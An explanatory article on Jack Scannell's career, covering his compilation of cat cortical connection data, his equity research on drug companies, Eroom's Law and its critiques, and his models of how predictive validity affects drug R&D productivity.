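# Jack Scannell's career: from neuroscience to the study of drug-industry productivity

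## Career outline and early research on the wiring of the brain

Jack Scannell trained as a neuroscientist, became an investment analyst covering drug companies, and now runs a biotechnology firm, Etheros. He is best known for his work on research and development (R&D) in the drug industry, which covers everything from the first idea for a drug to its approval. In 2012 he and his co-authors coined the term Eroom's Law to describe how new US drug approvals per inflation-adjusted billion dollars of R&D halved about every nine years from 1950 to 2010. "Eroom" is "Moore" spelled backwards, after Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip. More recently, according to the biography in the National Academies' *A Conversation with Dr. Jack Scannell, CEO of Etheros Pharmaceuticals Corp*, he has concentrated on predictive validity, which is how closely the ranking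 of drug candidates in a test system, such as a cell culture or a mouse, matches the ranking that tests in patients would give.

Much of this work depends on a distinction between two kinds of efficiency. Input efficiency is how cheaply and quickly a laboratory can do a single research task, such as sequencing DNA or testing a compound. Output efficiency is how much the whole R&D process yields for the money spent, for example new drugs approved per billion dollars. One can rise while the other falls, as happened in drug R&D for decades. Scannell told his interviewer, Lubroth, in *A Conversation with Jack Scannell* that DNA sequencing, protein structure analysis and computational drug design all became much more efficient while output efficiency fell.

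### Posts and dates

No single public source dates Scannell's whole career, and the sources disagree in places. The fullest dated account is a short biography from the GoldLab Foundation. Zonebourse, a French market-data site, lists start and end dates for his bank jobs. *Jack Scannell*, a speaker page from the health economics society ISPOR, names his consulting company but gives no dates. Scannell gave Lubroth approximate years for his later posts. The best evidence for his academic period is Newcastle University's list of his papers, *Browsing publications by Dr Jack Scannell*.

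| Period | Degree or post | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Years not public | Medical sciences, Cambridge | GoldLab Foundation, ISPOR and National Academies agree on the degree |
| Years not public | Doctorate in physiology, Oxford | GoldLab Foundation and ISPOR; National Academies has "neuroscience" |
| Papers dated 1999–2003 | Research linked to Newcastle University | Newcastle University; no source dates a post there |
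| 1999–2005 | Boston Consulting Group, health care and financial clients | GoldLab Foundation |
| 2005–2012 | Sanford Bernstein, drug-industry investment research | GoldLab Foundation; Zonebourse has 2010 to July 2012 |
| After Bernstein | e-Therapeutics, head of discovery research | Order from GoldLab Foundation; no exact dates |
| Years uncertain | Independent consulting, including JW Scannell Analytics | GoldLab Foundation, ISPOR |
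| 2016–2019 | UBS, analyst | Zonebourse |
| 2022 onwards | Etheros, co-founder and chief executive | Founding year from Lubroth; title from National Academies |

The sources conflict most over when Scannell started at Bernstein. The GoldLab Foundation says he led the firm's European health care team from 2005 to 2012, while Zonebourse says he became a senior research analyst there in 2010. Scannell told Lubroth that he worked in equity research "on and off" from around 2005 until around 2019, which fits the earlier date better. (Equity research means studying listed companies and advising investors whether to buy, hold or sell their shares.) Perhaps he joined in 2005 and took a more senior title in 2010, but no document confirms this.

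The National Academies biography doesn't make clear whether Scannell ran a healthcare team at both UBS and Bernstein, because it mentions the two banks together and then "the European Healthcare teams". Zonebourse lists him at UBS only as an analyst, in two of the bank's legal entities, with end dates in March and October 2019.

Scannell's consulting years are hard to date because he seems to have consulted more than once. The GoldLab Foundation text describes him as consulting after e-Therapeutics and does not mention UBS, which would make sense if it was written before 2016. He was consulting again, on disease models, when he co-founded Etheros.

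According to the biography, Scannell was at Boston Consulting Group from 1999, but Newcastle University lists papers of his from every year up to 2003. The two records may well be compatible, because journals can take a year or more to print a finished paper and co-authors often complete work after a colleague has left. However, no public source establishes that this is what happened, and the list does not show that he held a paid post at Newcastle in any of those years.

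Scannell told Lubroth that he went to university to become a doctor and then decided that neuroscience was probably more interesting. The two labels for his doctorate hardly conflict, since the GoldLab Foundation describes it as physiology, with computational neuroscience in brackets. No public source gives its year or the title of the thesis. His papers give a rough idea of when he was at Oxford. He was publishing on the cat's brain by 1993, and Scannell, Sengpiel and colleagues still gave the University Laboratory of Physiology, Oxford, as their address in *Visual motion processing in the anterior ectosylvian sulcus of the cat* (1996).

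### Compiling a map of the cat's cortex

Two senior scientists, Colin Blakemore and Malcolm Young, appear repeatedly on the early papers. Blakemore was an Oxford physiologist who studied vision. Young worked in the same laboratory and moved to Newcastle as professor of psychology in October 1994, according to *e-Therapeutics*, Newcastle University's account of how his research later led to a company.

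Their subject was the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, which anatomists divide into dozens of areas. To find out which areas connect, an anatomist injects a tracer, a chemical that nerve cells take up and carry along their fibres. Some tracers travel from the cell body to the far end of the fibre, and others travel back. The tracer turns up in places connected to the injected spot. The method can resolve single cells, but one injection covers only a tiny part of the brain. By the early 1990s the results were scattered across decades of journals. In *The connectional organization of the cortico-thalamic system of the cat*, Scannell, Burns and colleagues (1999) called such data "too complicated to analyse with naked intuition".

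Scannell and Young published a first analysis of the cat's cortex in 1993. In 1995, Scannell, Blakemore and Young published the full analysis, which covered 1,139 reported connections between 65 areas.

The first step was to read the literature and convert its findings to one format. The best description of the resulting database is in *A predictive model of the cat cortical connectome* (Beul, Grant and Hilgetag, 2014), which tested the database almost twenty years later. Claus Hilgetag had been a co-author of Scannell's in the 1990s, so the test was not done entirely by outsiders. The data came from 96 articles reporting tracer studies published between 1968 and 1991. Different anatomists had drawn the borders of areas differently, so the compilers had to translate every finding onto a single map. They then rated each connection 1 for sparse, 2 for intermediate or 3 for dense. Where an article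 reported a connection without its strength, they also entered a 2, according to *From Modular to Centralized Organization of Synchronization in Functional Areas* (Gómez-Gardeñes, Zamora-López and colleagues, 2010), so a 2 can mean either intermediate or unreported strength.

The result is a table with 65 rows and 65 columns, covering 65 × 64 = 4,160 possible one-way connections between different areas. The 1,139 reported connections make up 27.4% of these, the density given in *The Laplacian spectrum of neural networks*.

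### Turning the table into a picture

The second step was to look for groups of areas in this table, using an optimisation technique called non-metric multidimensional scaling. It represents each area as a point and moves the points until strongly connected areas lie close together and unconnected ones lie far apart. "Non-metric" means that only the order of the distances matters. If a dense connection joins areas A and B, a sparse one joins B and C, and nothing joins A and C, then A–B should be the shortest distance and A–C the longest, by any amount.

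With 65 areas there are 2,080 pairs, and no flat picture will get all of them in the right order. The computer therefore looks for the arrangement with the smallest misfit. The standard measure of misfit, known as stress, is

S = √[ Σ(d_ij − δ_ij)² / Σ d_ij² ]

where d_ij is the distance between points i and j in the picture, and the δ_ij are the numbers closest to those distances that do respect the required order. A stress of zero means a perfect fit. Distance in the finished picture has nothing to do with distance in the brain. Two areas at opposite ends of the cortex will sit side by side if they have strong enough connections.

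The analyses found four clusters in the cat: one for vision, one for hearing, one for touch and movement, and a "fronto-limbic" group that includes frontal areas.

The method itself could have produced the pattern, because the raw data suit it poorly. With so few strength codes, thousands of cells in the table hold the same value, and the analyst has to decide whether pairs with the same code must end up equally far apart or may differ. Most cells also record no connection, so the table treats two areas that narrowly miss being connected the same as two areas with nothing in common. In a 1995 methods paper, *Non-metric multidimensional scaling in the analysis of neuroanatomical connection data*, Young, Scannell and colleagues made artificial data from layouts whose true distances they knew, and measured how well different versions of the technique recovered those distances. They then reanalysed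 real connections from the primate visual system with the versions that best removed the effects of sparse data. This was a fair test of the mathematics, but not of whether the connections in the table were right.

### Ranking the areas and testing wiring rules

In the third step, Scannell and his co-authors ordered the areas of the visual system from those nearest the eye's input to those furthest from it. The cortex has six layers, and the layers in which a connection begins and ends give a clue to its direction. For their 1995 paper, they used criteria from Daniel Felleman and David Van Essen's earlier work on the monkey. An "ascending" connection starts in the upper layers, or in both upper and deep layers, and ends mainly in layer four, in the middle. A "descending" one starts in the deep layers, or in both, and avoids layer four at its destination. A "lateral" one starts in both and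 ends throughout the full depth of the cortex. The literature contained enough detail for them to classify 133 connections among 22 visual areas. They then stacked the areas so that as many connections as possible pointed the right way, with ascending ones going up and descending ones going down.

This part of the work has held up least well. Beul and colleagues found that areas on neighbouring levels of the hierarchy were no more likely to be connected than areas several levels apart. Levels did predict whether a connection was ascending or descending, but that was circular, because the compilers had used those directions to assign the levels. Hilgetag, Young and a colleague had also shown in 1996 that large numbers of different orderings fit such data equally well.

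The fourth step was to test whether a simple rule could produce the whole pattern. The obvious candidate is that areas connect with their neighbours, which would require less fibre. To test this, the 1995 paper included a second table of which areas share a border. One can then predict a connection for every pair of neighbours, or for every pair with at most one area between them, and compare the predictions with the reported connections.

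Beul and colleagues reused that table, after correcting some entries that did not match the published map, and counted the borders between each pair of areas. The share of examined pairs with a connection fell at every step as the count rose from one to six. Proximity matters a great deal, but a rule that only neighbours connect misses many real connections, since only about three quarters of them crossed three borders or fewer. Areas whose layers look alike under the microscope were also more likely to connect. Using both factors, the team could tell present from absent connections with more than 85% accuracy in the cases where their model's confidence was reasonably high.

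### Adding the thalamus

In 1999 Scannell and colleagues extended the approach to the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that relays signals to and from the cortex. They gathered about 1,500 connections from the literature, about 850 among 53 areas of the cortex and about 650 between the cortex and 42 nuclei (clusters of nerve cells) in the thalamus. They used two other methods of finding groups alongside the scaling technique, so that the result did not depend on a single method.

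Four systems emerged again, now with each part of the thalamus attached to the cortex it serves. The visual system, the auditory system and the combined system for touch and movement were each broadly hierarchical. The highest levels of all three were linked to the fourth system, the fronto-limbic, and the touch-and-movement system was especially close to it.

### What compiled data can and cannot show

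A compilation like this can reveal patterns that no single tracer study could. Beul and colleagues noted that by 2014 other papers had cited the 1995 work 246 times, and that it still contained most of the existing tracing data for the cat's cortex. SciCrunch, a registry of research resources, lists the 1999 tables in a collection of brain networks that researchers use for analysis.

Its main weakness is missing data. The full database has about 1,400 entries, some of which record that an anatomist looked for a connection and found none. For 67% of the possible connections, nobody had reported anything either way. The downloadable database distinguished absent connections from unknown ones, but the results printed in the 1995 article did not, so figures such as the 27.4% density count every unknown connection as absent. If 1,139 of the 1,400 entries are connections and the rest are confirmed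 absences, the true density could be anywhere from 27% to about 94%.

The gaps are not random either. Among the entries that Beul and colleagues could analyse, 77% were connections that exist, compared with earlier estimates of 50% or 66% for the cortex. They attribute the excess to anatomists rarely setting out to look for absent connections. Anatomists had also studied some kinds of area more than others, so an area may look like a hub partly because it was studied more.

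Individual entries can also be wrong. A tracer may leak into fibres that only pass through the injection site, suggesting a connection that doesn't exist, or cells may take up too little tracer to reveal a real one. Every entry also depends on where the compilers drew their borders, and anatomists still disagree about the borders in every region of the cat's cortex.

Even a perfect wiring diagram would not show what each brain area does, but Scannell and his colleagues could use the connections they had compiled to make a prediction. They suspected that a little-studied region, the anterior ectosylvian visual area, handled motion at an advanced level. Most motion-sensitive cells in the visual cortex respond only to movement at right angles to the edge they see, which can differ from the movement of the whole object. At the time, scientists knew of only one area with many cells that responded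 to the movement of the whole pattern, and it was in primates. In the 1996 experiment, Scannell and his colleagues recorded from nerve cells while showing moving gratings and plaids, which are two gratings laid across each other. Of the cells that responded strongly and preferred a direction, 55% clearly followed the whole pattern, and only one cell clearly followed the separate gratings. This is good evidence that experimenters can use anatomy to decide where to look, although they needed the recordings to find out what the cells did, and one successful prediction does not show how often such predictions fail.

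Scannell also studied whether the effects of brain damage reveal what each area does. Neurologists have long relied on the "double dissociation": if damage to area A impairs one task but not another, and damage to area B does the reverse, they conclude that each area handles the task impaired by its loss. Young, Hilgetag and Scannell modelled the brain's orienting systems, which direct attention and movement towards a stimulus, and reproduced experiments in which lesions had paradoxical effects. Their analysis showed that even a double dissociation does not give reliable conclusions. Areas in a network depend on one another, so a lesion in one changes activity in others. Young, Hilgetag and Scannell (2000) examined the same question using the compiled connections in *On imputing function to structure from the behavioural effects of brain lesions*.

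### Other papers, and the move away from neuroscience

Two of the papers on the Newcastle University list are on subjects other than the brain's wiring, and they give some idea of his quantitative range. He published *Prey scan at random to evade observant predators* with Gilbert Roberts and John Lazarus in 2001. A watching predator can time its attack if an animal raises its head at regular intervals, and irregular scanning prevents this. *Estimating prokaryotic diversity and its limits*, which he published with Thomas Curtis and William Sloan in 2002, is about how many kinds of bacteria and similar organisms exist, a number far too large to count directly.

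In 2003 Young took the network methods into medicine by founding e-Therapeutics, on the idea that the mathematics he had applied to connections between brain areas would also work for interactions between proteins. Scannell later joined the company. He told Lubroth that he became interested in the productivity of drug research through drug and biotech investment, where he looked at long-term productivity trends and found them "very depressing". He doesn't link this interest to the brain maps.

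## Investment research and the discovery of Eroom's Law

Scannell worked on drug and biotech companies as a management consultant at Boston Consulting Group. He then moved into equity research, where analysts forecast a company's sales and profits and question its managers before giving advice on its shares.

He wrote the Eroom's Law paper at the research firm Sanford Bernstein, but the public record of his everyday work is much better for UBS, the Swiss bank he joined later. *Analysen von Jack Scannell*, a list on a German financial website, contains 50 ratings he issued at UBS between 9 October 2017 and 26 April 2019. Of these, 21 are for Roche, 13 for AstraZeneca and 9 for Sanofi, and all 43 are "Neutral", meaning he recommended neither buying nor selling. In October 2017 he rated Bayer, Merck and Novo Nordisk as "buy". The list doesn't include his reasons. Many entries probably mark a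 new report rather than a new opinion, since analysts often repeat a rating when a company publishes results.

Roche's *Q4 2017 Earnings Call Transcript* (2018) records Scannell asking about two kinds of risk when the company presented its annual results on 1 February 2018. In Alzheimer's disease, he said, the technical risk was huge but the commercial risk was small, because nothing yet worked and any success would sell. Cancer was closer to the reverse. More drugs seemed to work, but by his count companies had about a thousand immuno-oncology drugs (which turn the immune system against tumours) in clinical development. He asked how Roche allowed for the chance that a drug would work well and still make no money.

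Severin Schwan, Roche's chief executive, agreed with the distinction and said the company's main hurdle was whether a drug would be medically different from its rivals. Roche was checking interim results for its Alzheimer's candidate, gantenerumab, to limit the cost of failure. Scannell also asked whether European health systems would pay for Perjeta, a breast cancer drug, as an add-on to surgery. Daniel O'Day, who ran the drug division, expected the usual arrangement, in which Roche gives a discount as the number of eligible patients grows. Five days later Scannell rated Roche "Neutral" again.

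### Measuring what research earns

Both questions were about the return on a company's research spending. A drug company may spend on a project for a decade before it earns anything, and its shareholders could have invested the money elsewhere. The cost of capital is the return they could expect from an equally risky investment. If research earns less than that, the shareholders would be better off if the company paid the money out to them.

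In *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, an essay for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, Scannell used two measures of this return. Return on equity is a year's net profit divided by the owners' capital tied up in the business. For drug companies the ordinary accounts need adjusting, because accountants treat a factory as a lasting asset but usually treat research as a cost of the year in which it happens. Suppose a company makes $20 million a year on $50 million of equity, a return of 40%. If its profits also depend on $150 million of past research, the owners really have $200 million tied up, and the return is 10%. (The profit figure needs adjusting too, but the corrections roughly cancel when research spending is steady.)

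The internal rate of return works like the interest rate on a savings account. It is the rate r that satisfies

Σ CF_t / (1 + r)^t = 0

where CF_t is the cash flow in year t, negative while the company is spending and positive once it is earning. A company that spends $100 million and gets $200 million back ten years later earns about 7.2% a year. If the same money takes fifteen years to arrive, it earns about 4.7%.

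Scannell found a similar pattern with both measures. He told Lubroth that returns were unusually good from the 1960s, when his data begin, until around 2000, and then declined. In recent years they were probably below the cost of capital, with perhaps a small recovery lately because of the GLP-1 drugs for diabetes and obesity. Before 2000, profits grew fast enough to cover the rising cost of research. In the early 1960s the industry's net income was about twice its R&D spending. By the time of the OECD essay, R&D spending exceeded net income.

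A third approach uses companies' internal figures for individual projects. The consulting firm Deloitte publishes a series of this kind, but single years of such a series don't mean much. Deloitte's reported return jumped to 6.8% in 2021 and then fell to 1.2% in 2022, the lowest on record. Much of that fall occurred because the calculation covers only late-stage projects, so it excluded the most valuable COVID-19 products once regulators had approved them.

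The swing also illustrates why companies keep investing when average returns are poor. In a 2020 interview quoted in the article *Cancer medicines*, Scannell called returns on R&D "stochastic and skewed". A few very big drugs earn a disproportionate share of the profits, and chance plays a large part in which companies find them. As long as some companies are succeeding, managers at the others can plausibly defend their spending.

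### The puzzle behind the paper

In a talk for the organisation Consilium Scientific, Scannell described how he became interested in the question. Drug companies gave politicians and investment analysts like him a standard account of their work. In this account, they choose a drug target, the molecule in the body that a drug is designed to act on, and check that it matters in the disease. They then test large numbers of compounds against it, improve the best ones, try them in animals and start trials in people. Scannell called this a caricature, but said it was the industry's own.

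If that account were right, more efficient research inputs should have made new drugs cheaper. By Scannell's figures, DNA sequencing became about 10 billion times cheaper between the late 1960s and 2010, and X-ray crystallography, which reveals the shape of proteins, became roughly 10,000 times cheaper. Yet the cost of each approved drug rose about a hundredfold over much the same period, and he became "inordinately interested" in how both could be true.

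He dates this realisation to the very late 1990s and early 2000s, when he was "working in investment commercial world". This was before he joined Bernstein, so he may well have first noticed the problem as a consultant and pursued it later as an analyst, when he had the data and a reason to do so.

### What the 2012 paper measured

"Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency" appeared in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* in 2012. Scannell wrote it with Alex Blanckley and Helen Boldon, both of Bernstein, and the medicinal chemist Brian Warrington. Warrington brought laboratory experience that the analysts lacked. In the early 1970s he had worked with the pharmacologist James Black on the H2 antagonists, which reduce stomach acid.

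To measure efficiency, Scannell and his co-authors counted the new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved, including both chemical molecules and biologics, which are medicines made using living cells. They divided this count by the drug and biotech industries' R&D spending, adjusted for inflation. US consumer prices rose about ninefold between 1950 and 2010, so without the adjustment the fall in efficiency would look several times worse.

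Halving every nine years, the ratio fell by about 7.4% a year and halved about 6.7 times between 1950 and 2010. A dollar of research in 2010 therefore bought roughly a hundredth of what it had bought in 1950. By 2010 a new drug took an average of $2.17 billion of R&D, including the cost of failures, according to *Decelerating change in the pharmaceutical industry*, a post about the paper on the blog Soft Machines. The implied average for 1950 is about $22 million.

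Drug approvals fluctuated between 20 and 30 a year until about 2010, so nearly all of the decline in approvals per dollar came from growth in spending. With approvals flat, for that ratio to halve every nine years, real spending had to grow by about 8% a year for six decades.

### Four proposed causes

Scannell and his co-authors called the first cause the "better than the Beatles" problem. If every new song had to be better than the Beatles, and anyone could download the Beatles' whole catalogue for free and never tire of it, few people would release new music. Old drugs compete with new ones in this way because they keep working after their patents expire, when the price often falls to around a tenth of what it was. On the podcast Beginner's Mind in 2023, Scannell gave metformin, an old and cheap diabetes drug, as the pharmaceutical equivalent of the Beatles. Generic drugs have risen from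 about a third of US prescriptions in 1994 to over 90% now. This is good for patients, but it pushes companies towards diseases they have failed to treat before.

The second cause, the "cautious regulator", is the tendency of safety rules to tighten after each scandal and rarely loosen. The best-known case is thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects. In response, the US Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendment in 1962, which required companies to prove that a drug works before selling it. Scannell told Lubroth that he might now rename this cause, since the name seems to blame the regulator for what society expects. He doubted that most people would want to return to 1950, when doctors treated patients as "experimental material".

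"Throw money at it" is the habit of answering problems with more staff and bigger budgets. Returns had been good for decades, so spending more looked sensible, and a large budget also signalled status. The crowd of cancer drugs that Scannell raised with Roche is a later example of investment in pursuit of a visible reward. He described it to Lubroth as gold-rush economics, with so many candidates for so few targets that he would be surprised if the average investor in US cancer research did well, though he said he had not seen a proper analysis. He thinks the habit of throwing money at problems has probably changed somewhat since returns began to fall.

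The last cause is the "basic research–brute force bias", the tendency to overestimate how much molecular biology and the rapid testing of huge numbers of compounds improve the odds of finding a drug that works in people. Scannell used antibiotics as the example in his Consilium talk. In 1932 Gerhard Domagk, a scientist at Bayer, tested a couple of hundred compounds and found Prontosil, probably the most broadly useful antibacterial drug until penicillin. Between 1995 and 2005 several companies used bacterial genomes to pick about 70 targets and ran well over 100 screening campaigns against them, many with more than half a million compounds. They found nothing worth testing in patients. Scannell still considers this category broadly right but would describe its contents differently. By 2023 he was calling it the "misindustrialisation of science", and he later studied the quality of the tests.

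The paper also proposed a remedy in the form of "Dead Drugs Officers", executives whose job would be to explain why a company's drug candidates had failed. Scientific American's *Is Science Hitting a Wall?, Part 2* highlighted this proposal.

### The trend stops

The decline ended at about the same time as the paper's data. *Breaking Eroom's Law* (Ringel, Scannell and colleagues, 2020) extended the series and found a break in the trend around 2010, followed by a modest rise. Scannell's three co-authors, Michael Ringel, Mathias Baedeker and Ulrik Schulze, all worked for Boston Consulting Group, his former employer, whose health care practice paid for the research. The firm advises many of the world's largest drug companies, which had an interest in good news about their productivity. But the evidence for the break includes FDA approvals, which anyone can count and which have roughly doubled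 since 2010.

During this improvement, however, the number of eligible patients per new drug fell, partly because companies turned to rare diseases. Scannell's explanation is that genetics has made it easier to match a disease mechanism with the patients who have it, especially when a single faulty gene causes the disease. Researchers can then often build a laboratory model that behaves like the human disease. Genetics has helped much less with common diseases that have many causes.

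Commentators disagree about what happened next. On *Journal Club*, a podcast from the venture capital firm a16z, Pande, Richardson and Conde (2020) took the paper to mean that costs had stabilised, and discussed whether Eroom's Law was broken for good. *AI Versus Eroom's Law*, in the newsletter Century of Bio, credits Scannell with showing that the decline has "steadily continued". But in 2026 Scannell told Lubroth that the number of drugs per billion dollars has "bumped around flat" since 2010, meaning that it has stopped falling but has not started to rise.

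A flat ratio is a bigger change than it sounds, because if the halving had continued from 2010 to 2026, research would now yield less than a third as many drugs per dollar as it did in 2010. But if approvals doubled while the ratio barely moved, real spending must have roughly doubled too, so the industry is getting more drugs mostly by spending more.

### How much the trend can bear

Scannell himself concedes many of the measure's problems. For example, it counts every approval equally. The mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 let billions of people return to normal life, while most new drugs bring marginal benefits and little revenue. Healthy years of life gained would be a better measure of output, but nobody can calculate it precisely, because doctors spend years or decades working out how best to use a drug.

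This objection is serious for small changes but weak against the main result, a hundredfold fall. To cancel that fall, the average new drug of 2010 would have to be worth a hundred times the average new drug of 1950. Yet the 1950s and 1960s produced the first antipsychotics and antidepressants, and Scannell sees a case for calling the years from around 1940 to 1970 a golden age. The objection is much stronger against the rise after 2010, because a drug for a few thousand people counts as much as one for millions. Even so, a drug for a rare disease may transform the lives of the few people who take it.

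The data have also changed over time. Scannell calls such long series "a Frankenstein's monster", put together from datasets that don't quite match. An FDA approval today requires far more evidence than one in the early 1960s did. The inflation adjustment is imperfect too. If scientists' pay and the price of running trials rose faster than general prices, part of the apparent fall in efficiency reflects more expensive labour and services rather than less productive research. But only a very large difference in inflation rates would explain most of the fall.

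Spending comes years before the approvals it pays for, so dividing this year's approvals by this year's spending mismatches the two. When spending grows steadily, the mismatch changes the level of the ratio but barely changes its trend. Suppose real spending doubles every nine years, approvals stay flat, and research takes nine years to produce a drug. Comparing each year's approvals with spending nine years earlier makes the industry look twice as productive in every year, but the ratio still halves every nine years. The delay matters more for the break in the trend around 2010, because approvals in the 2010s came partly from research begun in the 2000s. It is therefore hard to tell from the timing of the break when research improved.

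A different bias affects samples of well-known companies. A company usually becomes well known through a big success, and its results then tend to fall back towards the average, so a group of famous firms can appear to decline when the industry has not. This bias is relevant to the internal rates of return, which Scannell took from a sample of large firms. It is less of a problem for the count of approvals, which covers the whole industry, or for his return-on-equity figures, which include nearly all listed US drug and biotech companies.

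Even a perfect data series could not show what caused the fall, because the four proposed causes operated over the same decades and pushed in the same direction. A one-off event such as the 1962 law would produce a step rather than sixty years of steady decline, so the regulatory explanation needs rules that kept tightening. Scannell admits in the OECD essay that the causes are "more obscure than the decline itself" and that researchers have not ranked them well. He considers the Beatles problem the most important. Riccaboni (2012), in *Is There a Productivity Crisis in Pharmaceutical R&D?*, also gave a prominent place to a shift in the kinds of project that companies pursue. A move towards harder diseases would lower the average yield even if companies were as good as ever at each disease.

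The usual rival explanation is that the industry has already picked the low-hanging fruit, the drugs that were easy to find. In *When Quality Beats Quantity*, Scannell and Bosley (2016) replied that people who make this argument rarely say what the fruit is and may underestimate how hard the old discoveries were. They added that a successful drug reduces the value of finding another but doesn't make the next one harder to find. Their sharpest objection was that the argument risks being circular, because its supporters infer that the remaining drugs are hard to find from how slowly the industry is finding them.

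They then conceded that some low-hanging fruit may be real, namely the laboratory and animal models that predict well what a drug will do in patients. Good models lead to good drugs, which eventually become cheap generics and remove the commercial reason to keep working on the disease. Companies then stop using those models and are left with diseases whose models have never predicted drug effects well.

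## Consulting, university affiliations and models of research decisions

Scannell developed this argument about models while running his own consultancy, JW Scannell Analytics, which was incorporated on 19 August 2014, according to Companies House, the British company register. By 2022 it was selling advice to drug companies, financial firms and businesses bringing new screening and disease models to market. He therefore had a commercial interest in persuading people that better models are worth paying for, and he declared it in his 2022 paper on the subject.

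He also held titles at two universities. The GoldLab Foundation lists him as an associate fellow of Oxford's Centre for the Advancement of Sustainable Medical Innovation (CASMI) and an honorary fellow in Edinburgh's School of Social and Political Sciences. A later Consilium Scientific biography describes him as an associate of Edinburgh's Innogen Institute and of the university's department of Science, Technology and Innovation Studies. These positions were probably unsalaried, since honorary fellows normally receive no salary and no source mentions one for the associate titles.

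Richard Barker, with whom Scannell wrote a paper in 2015, was his link to the Oxford centre's leadership. Barker had a 30-year business career in health care and founded CASMI as a joint centre of Oxford and University College London, according to Oxford Talks' *Interview with Professor Richard Barker, OBE*. He was still its director in 2015–16, when he set out ideas for faster approval of important treatments in an article for the British government, *How do we ensure earliest access to transformative health tech?*

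### Quality against quantity

Scannell's main collaborator on the mathematics was Jim Bosley, then at the Pennsylvania firm Clerbos. In *When Quality Beats Quantity* they treated drug research as a search through a huge set of candidates, nearly all of them useless. Each candidate has a true value, R, which is how well it would do in the final test, usually regulatory approval. Before that test, researchers see only a score, Y, from a model such as an infected mouse or a protein in a dish.

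R and Y each follow a bell curve and are measured in standard deviations from the average. The correlation between them, ρ, is the model's predictive validity. The scores rank the candidates perfectly if ρ is 1 and no better than chance if ρ is 0.

There are two thresholds. A candidate advances if its score reaches y_t, and it is good if its true value reaches r_t. Scannell and Bosley judged a model by its positive predictive value (PPV), the share of advancing candidates that are good:

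PPV = P(Y ≥ y_t and R ≥ r_t) / P(Y ≥ y_t)

The score threshold also represents the number of compounds a company tests. One candidate in 100 passes a threshold 2.32 standard deviations above average, so the company has to test about 100 to find one that advances. At 3.09 standard deviations, it has to test about 1,000. In this model, the only effect of faster and cheaper screening is to let a company set a higher threshold.

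Scannell and Bosley calculated the PPV when 1% of candidates are good and when only 1 in 100,000 is. Across much of the range they examined, raising the correlation by 0.1 improved the PPV more than testing ten times as many candidates did.

*Predictive validity in drug discovery*, a 2022 follow-up by Scannell, Bosley and colleagues, gives the clearest worked example. In its example, 1 candidate in 1,000 is good and the company advances the top 1 in 10,000. Raising the correlation from 0.4 to 0.5 then doubles the positive predictive value (PPV) from 5% to 10%. Without a higher correlation, the company would have to test about 40 times as many candidates to get the same improvement.

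The reason lies in the shape of the bell curve. Candidates with a score of y have an average true value of ρ × y, and their true values spread around that average with a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ²). Applied to the 2022 example, this gives:

| Correlation | Tested per candidate advanced | Average score of those advanced | Their average true value | Share that are good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 10,000 | 4.0 | 1.6 | 5% |
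| 0.5 | 10,000 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 10% |
| 0.4 | 400,000 | 4.8 | 1.9 | 10% |

A good drug needs a true value of about 3.1. Very high scores are so rare that 390,000 extra tests raise the average score by only 0.8, and when the correlation is weak, the average true value rises by less than half of that. With a better model, the true values are closer to the scores the company already has.

The trade-off between correlation and the amount of testing depends heavily on the thresholds. If only 1 candidate in 100,000 is good, the same equations make a rise in correlation from 0.3 to 0.4 equivalent to about a hundredfold increase in testing. But the positive predictive value only rises from about 0.06% to 0.18%, so nearly every candidate that advances is still useless. Extra testing helps much more when the model is already very good and good candidates are very rare. Scannell told Lubroth that "quality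 plus quantity" is best.

The result also applies only to the early stages of research. Scannell and Bosley looked at cases in which no more than a tenth of candidates are good and no more than a tenth advance. They warned that the numbers would differ in late clinical trials, where many candidates are good. When they repeated the analysis with other distributions, they often, but not always, got similar results.

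The two men also modelled the use of several tests in a row, as companies do. They set every threshold at the top tenth of candidates. One test with a correlation of 0.9 needed 14 candidates for each good one it found. Two tests at 0.7 needed 33, and three at 0.6 needed 70. A second test can even lower the PPV if it agrees closely with the first but poorly with the results in patients. Agreement between two laboratory models is therefore weak evidence that either of them is right.

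### What the 2022 paper added

Scannell and Bosley wrote the 2022 paper with John Hickman, Gerard Dawson, Hubert Truebel, Guilherme Ferreira, Duncan Richards and Mark Treherne. Hickman was at Manchester University and Richards at Oxford, while most of the others worked for companies in or around drug research.

They estimated the financial value of validity by treating everything a company does before its first human trials as a single test. Their financial model used published costs for a typical large drug company and set the profit per drug so that research earned 11% a year. In this model, raising the correlation by 0.1 was worth nearly as much as doubling the profit on every drug launched. The difference between 0.5 and 0.7 could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars for each candidate entering trials. Many biologists would regard those two correlations as much the same, and telling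 them apart with confidence would require a sample of hundreds of drugs.

These sums show what validity would be worth under the model's assumptions. Nobody has measured the correlation for a whole company's early research, so no particular company can use the dollar figures to work out how much it is losing.

Scannell and colleagues also proposed a way to judge models. An evaluator asks whether the model reproduces the biology of the human disease, whether its dosing and measurements match what will happen in trials, and whether the experiments are well run. The evaluator then defines the model's "domain of validity", meaning the diseases and treatments for which its results should hold. Physicists routinely define such limits for their own models, such as Newton's mechanics, which works for the moons of Neptune but not for electrons.

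Stroke research shows what such a check might catch. In 19 published animal studies of the drug tirilazad, the animals typically received it 10 minutes after the stroke began. In the human trials, which failed, the typical delay was five hours. The animal results may have been correct for patients treated within 10 minutes, but hardly any patients can be treated that quickly.

### Valuing a decision

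Even a company that knows it has a better test may be unable to say what the test is worth. The standard way to value a drug in development is risk-adjusted net present value (rNPV):

rNPV = r·p₁p₂…p_N − (c₁ + c₂p₁ + … + c_N·p₁p₂…p_(N−1))

Here r is the reward if the drug reaches the market, c_n is the cost of stage n and p_n is the chance of passing it, with all money discounted to today. Analysts usually take each p_n from historical averages and treat the stages as independent. Scannell called this "nonsense" in his interview with Lubroth, because companies run mid-stage trials to learn what will happen in late-stage ones.

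His alternative splits each chance of passing into two parts:

P(pass) = P(good) × true positive rate + P(bad) × false positive rate

The true positive rate is the share of good drugs that pass a test, and the false positive rate is the share of bad drugs that pass. Suppose 10% of candidate drugs are good, and 80% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones pass. Then 35% of all candidates pass (8% good and 27% bad), so about 23% of those that pass are good. If a better test halves the false positive rate to 15%, 21.5% of candidates pass, and about 37% of those are good.

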